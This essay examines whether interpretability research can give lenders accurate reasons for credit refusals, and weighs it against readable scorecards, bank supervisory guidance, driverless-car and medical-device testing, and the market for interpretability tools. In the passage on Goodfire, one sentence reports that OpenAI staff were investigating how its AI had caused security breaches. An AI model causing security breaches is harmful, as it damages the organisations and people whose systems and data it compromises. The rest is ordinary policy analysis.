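In these experiments, GPT-2 Small assessed whether somebody else's credit decision looked unlawful. It made no credit decisions itself, so the work could not produce a reason for a notice. Golgoon and colleagues say they did not use a specialised financial model such as BloombergGPT because it is not open source, which makes this kind of analysis impractical for outsiders.

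Tatsat and Shater (2025), two researchers at Barclays, came closer to lending in *Beyond the Black Box*. They used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma models. They wrote a few sentences like those in a loan file, some of them biased, and identified features that responded strongly to the bias. For each sentence, they calculated the share of active features that were bias-related. The system flagged a sentence that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk (41%) and passed one about an assessment based on income and debt (25%).

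The system could help a bank screen its staff's notes, but the test is weak. It used only a handful of invented sentences, and a quarter of the active features counted as bias-related even in neutral text. Detecting biased wording also doesn't show that bias caused a refusal.

In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a feature for credit risk while a Gemma model rated statements about companies' financial health. The model then classified 953 "very positive" statements correctly, up from 654. So the feature influenced the ratings, but the experiment did not test decisions about borrowers.

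Neither study produced a reason that a lender could put in a notice. Tatsat and Shater concede that finding an important neuron or attention head does not always show how something like a credit score affected the decision. They recommend combining mechanistic work with traditional attribution methods, and say mechanistic techniques are not yet widely used in real financial systems. A more useful test would take applications that a lending model refused, derive reasons from the model's features, and check those reasons by editing the same applications and rerunning the model.

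### Making the findings auditable

A lender that based its notices on internal features would also need to convince a regulator that the analysis was sound. Lan and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed way to show this. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare directly.

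Small choices of method can cause such conflicts. In activation patching, measuring the change in probabilities instead of the underlying scores can reverse the ranking of the important components. More than one circuit may also fit the same behaviour equally well. In the mortgage case, two competent analysts could therefore give different reasons for the same refusal, just as the SHAP tools produced different reasons in FinRegLab's test.

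Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. Practices that proved useful there would become guidelines for auditors, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They suggest some initial checks, including tests on random samples, on new data and on baselines where the method should find nothing. A mortgage lender, for example, could check whether its employment feature responds to gaps in a random sample of files. It could also switch off unrelated features to see whether this reverses refusals as often as switching off the employment feature does.

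These are proposals, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. The CFPB has withdrawn its 2022 circular, so lenders can't use it as current guidance on validating their methods. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but there is no agreed test of whether a mechanistic finding is accurate enough.

### Explanation or justification?

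Górski objects to relying on technical explanations alone. He distinguishes how a system arrives at a result from the reasons that support the result under legal and social norms. A judge might form a view on instinct, for example, but must still give legal grounds for it in the written judgment. Górski argues that technical accounts often give consumers nothing they can act on, so a lender can comply formally while the applicant learns little. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification.

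Some evidence supports his complaint. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including one from SHAP. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help a person exercise her rights. The panel was small, but if specialists struggled with these explanations, most borrowers probably would too.

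The best reply is that a justification can be sound and still misdescribe how the decision was made. The mortgage lender could write that high card balances are a recognised sign of risk and that its policy allows it to consider them. Both statements could be true even if the balances barely affected this refusal. In that case, the notice would be inaccurate under Regulation B and would fail the CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

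The two positions are compatible because Górski does not propose to replace technical explanation. The lender first has to establish what drove the decision, by editing the file, examining the model's features or both. It can then ask whether that factor was a proper basis for refusing the loan. Once it knows that the employment gap was decisive, it can check whether such gaps predict missed payments and whether this one was maternity leave. A notice citing card balances would have given the applicant no reason to raise either question.

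## Has opacity kept AI out of high-stakes work, and has interpretability paid?

Some US lenders were already using machine learning to decide who got a loan when Amodei wrote that opacity kept AI out of high-stakes finance. Upstart, a platform that arranges mainly personal loans, uses machine learning to assess applicants. It reported in its 2025 quarterly results that about 90% of its loans went from application to funding without human involvement.

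Banks have moved in the same direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, reported in December 2025 that some of them were using sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). FinRegLab (2026) also describes machine learning as increasingly common in financial services. Neither statement establishes how many lenders rely on such models or how often they use them for mortgages.

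*Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of responding firms used AI. The survey covers all of finance, so it gives only a rough idea of how widely AI is used in high-stakes work. About 55% of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half the firms were using AI that they said they only partly understood, largely because it came from outside suppliers.

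### Models that decide and models that read

A language model can help process a loan application without deciding whether to approve it. In a speech, the OCC (2025) listed "automation of loan origination processes" among the uses of AI it had seen at banks. Origination covers everything from collecting documents to paying out the money, so this does not show that a language model was approving or refusing loans.

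Suppose a language model reads a mortgage applicant's payslip and enters her monthly income. A scorecard then adds up her points, and the lender refuses the loan, with income as a principal reason. The lender can state that reason accurately without knowing how the model read the payslip. If the model misread $5,200 as $2,500, an employee can find the error by looking at the payslip, and a notice that names income gives the applicant a reason to ask for that check.

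The same model creates a harder problem if it summarizes the file for a loan officer. The summary may leave out a letter that explains a missed payment, and the officer would then decide without it. But the lender can still check the summary against the file. The legal bar can arise only when the model itself evaluates the evidence.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation produced after the fact cannot match an opaque model perfectly. If it did, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other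 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. For data organised into meaningful factors, such as income and payment history, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. She also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs as well.

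Her best evidence comes from home equity lending. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of home equity credit and explain it. Rudin and Radin describe the result in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that grouped related factors into sub-scores and combined those to predict default. It was about as accurate as the opaque models the team tried.

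That competition used 23 prepared factors, which suited a simple model. FinRegLab counters that machine learning can capture relationships that traditional statistical models miss, and that better predictions reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who cannot repay. A small loss of accuracy could therefore harm the applicants whom a readable model is supposed to protect. But a readable model can also account for combinations of factors. For example, a lender that finds late payments more worrying on large mortgages could add a separate line of points for that combination, and anyone could still read the model.

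Free text is a more serious limit because a scorecard cannot take an employer's letter as input. The lender could have a language model extract specified facts from the letter, such as the length of a gap between jobs, and enter them in the scorecard. This keeps the reasons readable but discards anything the lender did not think to specify. If the discarded information predicts repayment well, the lender has a commercial reason to want an opaque model and a use for methods that can explain it. Otherwise, Rudin's approach gives a mortgage lender a lawful way to use AI without waiting for interpretability research to mature.

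### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have duties to applicants, and supervisors also examine each bank's model risk management, which is how it controls the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

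Under SR 26-2, validating a model includes checking whether its design is sound and comparing its predictions with what happened later. Where a bank cannot easily evaluate a model's underlying theory, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. For example, a bank could examine how a neural network uses income, or compare its results with a scorecard's. The agencies do not say that interpretability has to involve a model's internal steps. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

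A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems under its own risk management practices. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores 40 known factors but not a language model that reads the whole mortgage file, even though the reasons for the language model's output are much harder to establish.

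An opinion article in American Banker defends part of this choice, arguing that the 2011 guidance suited predictable statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed careful adoption. If so, supervision may have hindered AI in banks more in practice than the duty to give applicants reasons did. But the article warns that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, and that examiners will still ask how a bank controls these systems.

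The OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time. In November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that covers credit decisions. The government now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among nine factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a particular use. The others include how serious the decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does on its own.

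In its supervisory framework for bank examiners, the OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that using AI does not change a bank's legal duties, but it does not require explainability. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to use the framework to assess their own systems. A bank may base its risk rating on the possible consequences and the degree of human oversight instead of on how sophisticated the technology is.

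Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected that this leaves refused applicants unprotected. It said the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also said the OCC had neglected the principle that boards and senior managers are responsible for a bank's risks. Morrison Foerster's summary does mention boards and senior managers, but only says that they "may" set limits and assign responsibility.

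A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Applicants already have the right to accurate reasons, as the group noted in an August submission to Democrats on a House committee. In that submission, Better Markets (2026) urged regulators to enforce the existing duty and to bring generative AI within SR 26-2. Audits would add more than the guarantee, because an applicant cannot tell on her own when a plausible reason is false, and neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to prove that its reasons are faithful.

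### Driverless cars and medical devices

Amodei also said AI was absent because developers could not put limits on its errors. Driverless cars are a good test of this explanation because their software relies on neural networks and a single mistake can kill someone.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). It counted 841 fewer crashes causing injury than it would expect from human drivers, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected from human drivers.

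The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Both comparisons still favour Waymo by a wide margin.

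California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The new restriction will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and the California halt was the state's second that year.

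The department withdrew permission because Waymo's cars entered the closure, and Waymo can regain it by showing that the problem is fixed. To do this, its engineers will probably need to know why the cars went in, which they may learn from sensor recordings and simulations without tracing circuits inside a neural network.

Medical regulation also relies mainly on measured performance. By January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Many reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. In draft guidance that month, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe a model's design and training data, report how well it works for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it. A manufacturer can do this without explaining the model's internal steps.

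IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on patients at ten primary care clinics. It detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, exceeding the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% they had set in advance.

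US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the medical device rules if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Manufacturers can still sell opaque software, but they have to go through the FDA's process first, which adds to the cost of getting to market.

### What the statistics can miss

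The best argument for requiring more than good results is that rare failures may not appear in them. Suppose a failure happens at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without seeing it is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-rn}$$

To rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence, a company needs enough failure-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

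Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Waymo's analysis covered about that distance. Any death would increase the distance required, and miles driven before a major software update would be weaker evidence about the new system.

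Medical trials are much smaller. If a particular failure never occurs among 900 patients, the same formula rules out only rates above about 1 in 300. A hospital network that screens 100,000 people could still see hundreds of such failures.

Failures may also be concentrated in situations that an average hides. An 82% reduction across all driving is little evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway lane at night. Because the cars in a fleet share software, several can make the same mistake in the same place, as the three cars on Route 101 did.

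A model can perform well for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from different hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. They could also identify very accurately which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's, a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Testing the networks on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have revealed this.

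Interpretability could help developers notice such a shortcut before patients are harmed, but Zech and colleagues found this one by testing at other hospitals. Current interpretability methods cannot set a reliable limit on rare errors, because a failure may arise in model activity that a sparse autoencoder does not capture. For now, they are more useful for suggesting what to test than for replacing tests. Regulators have given permission on the basis of testing, although Waymo's repeated incursions show that a regulator can withdraw permission when a fix fails.

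### Who pays for interpretability?

Anthropic has grown very quickly since Amodei said it would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reports annualised revenue of more than $47 billion in 2026. That revenue does not show why customers chose Claude. They may, for example, have wanted a better programming assistant without ever asking how the model works.

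When Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, it promised analysts links to the source documents behind an answer, so they could check the figures. Such links are useful in a regulated firm, and customers may well pay for them. But a link to a company's accounts shows where a number came from without showing which of the model's features or circuits produced the answer. A competitor could offer the same links without doing any mechanistic interpretability research.

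Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research, is a more direct test of demand. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025 (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Goodfire later announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn in the future, and the announcement gives no revenue figure.

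SiliconANGLE (2026) names Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire examined a Prima Mente model and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also lists the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft as partners, and says it used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations. The Mayo Clinic works in a heavily regulated field, but the joint work Goodfire describes is scientific discovery and model improvement, not explaining decisions to individual patients. Goodfire names no lender as a customer or partner.

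AI developers may be the more eager buyers of interpretability. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI wanted to diagnose its own models, which is closer to the "MRI for AI" in Amodei's essay than to explaining a lending decision to a borrower.

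In lending, mechanistic interpretability would also have to compete with cheaper tools, including free SHAP software. A bank would need evidence that looking inside a model gives it more accurate reasons for its decisions, or lets it safely approve loans it would refuse using a scorecard. Anthropic's revenue and Goodfire's funding are not evidence of either, so the advantage Amodei hoped for in regulated decisions remains unproven.
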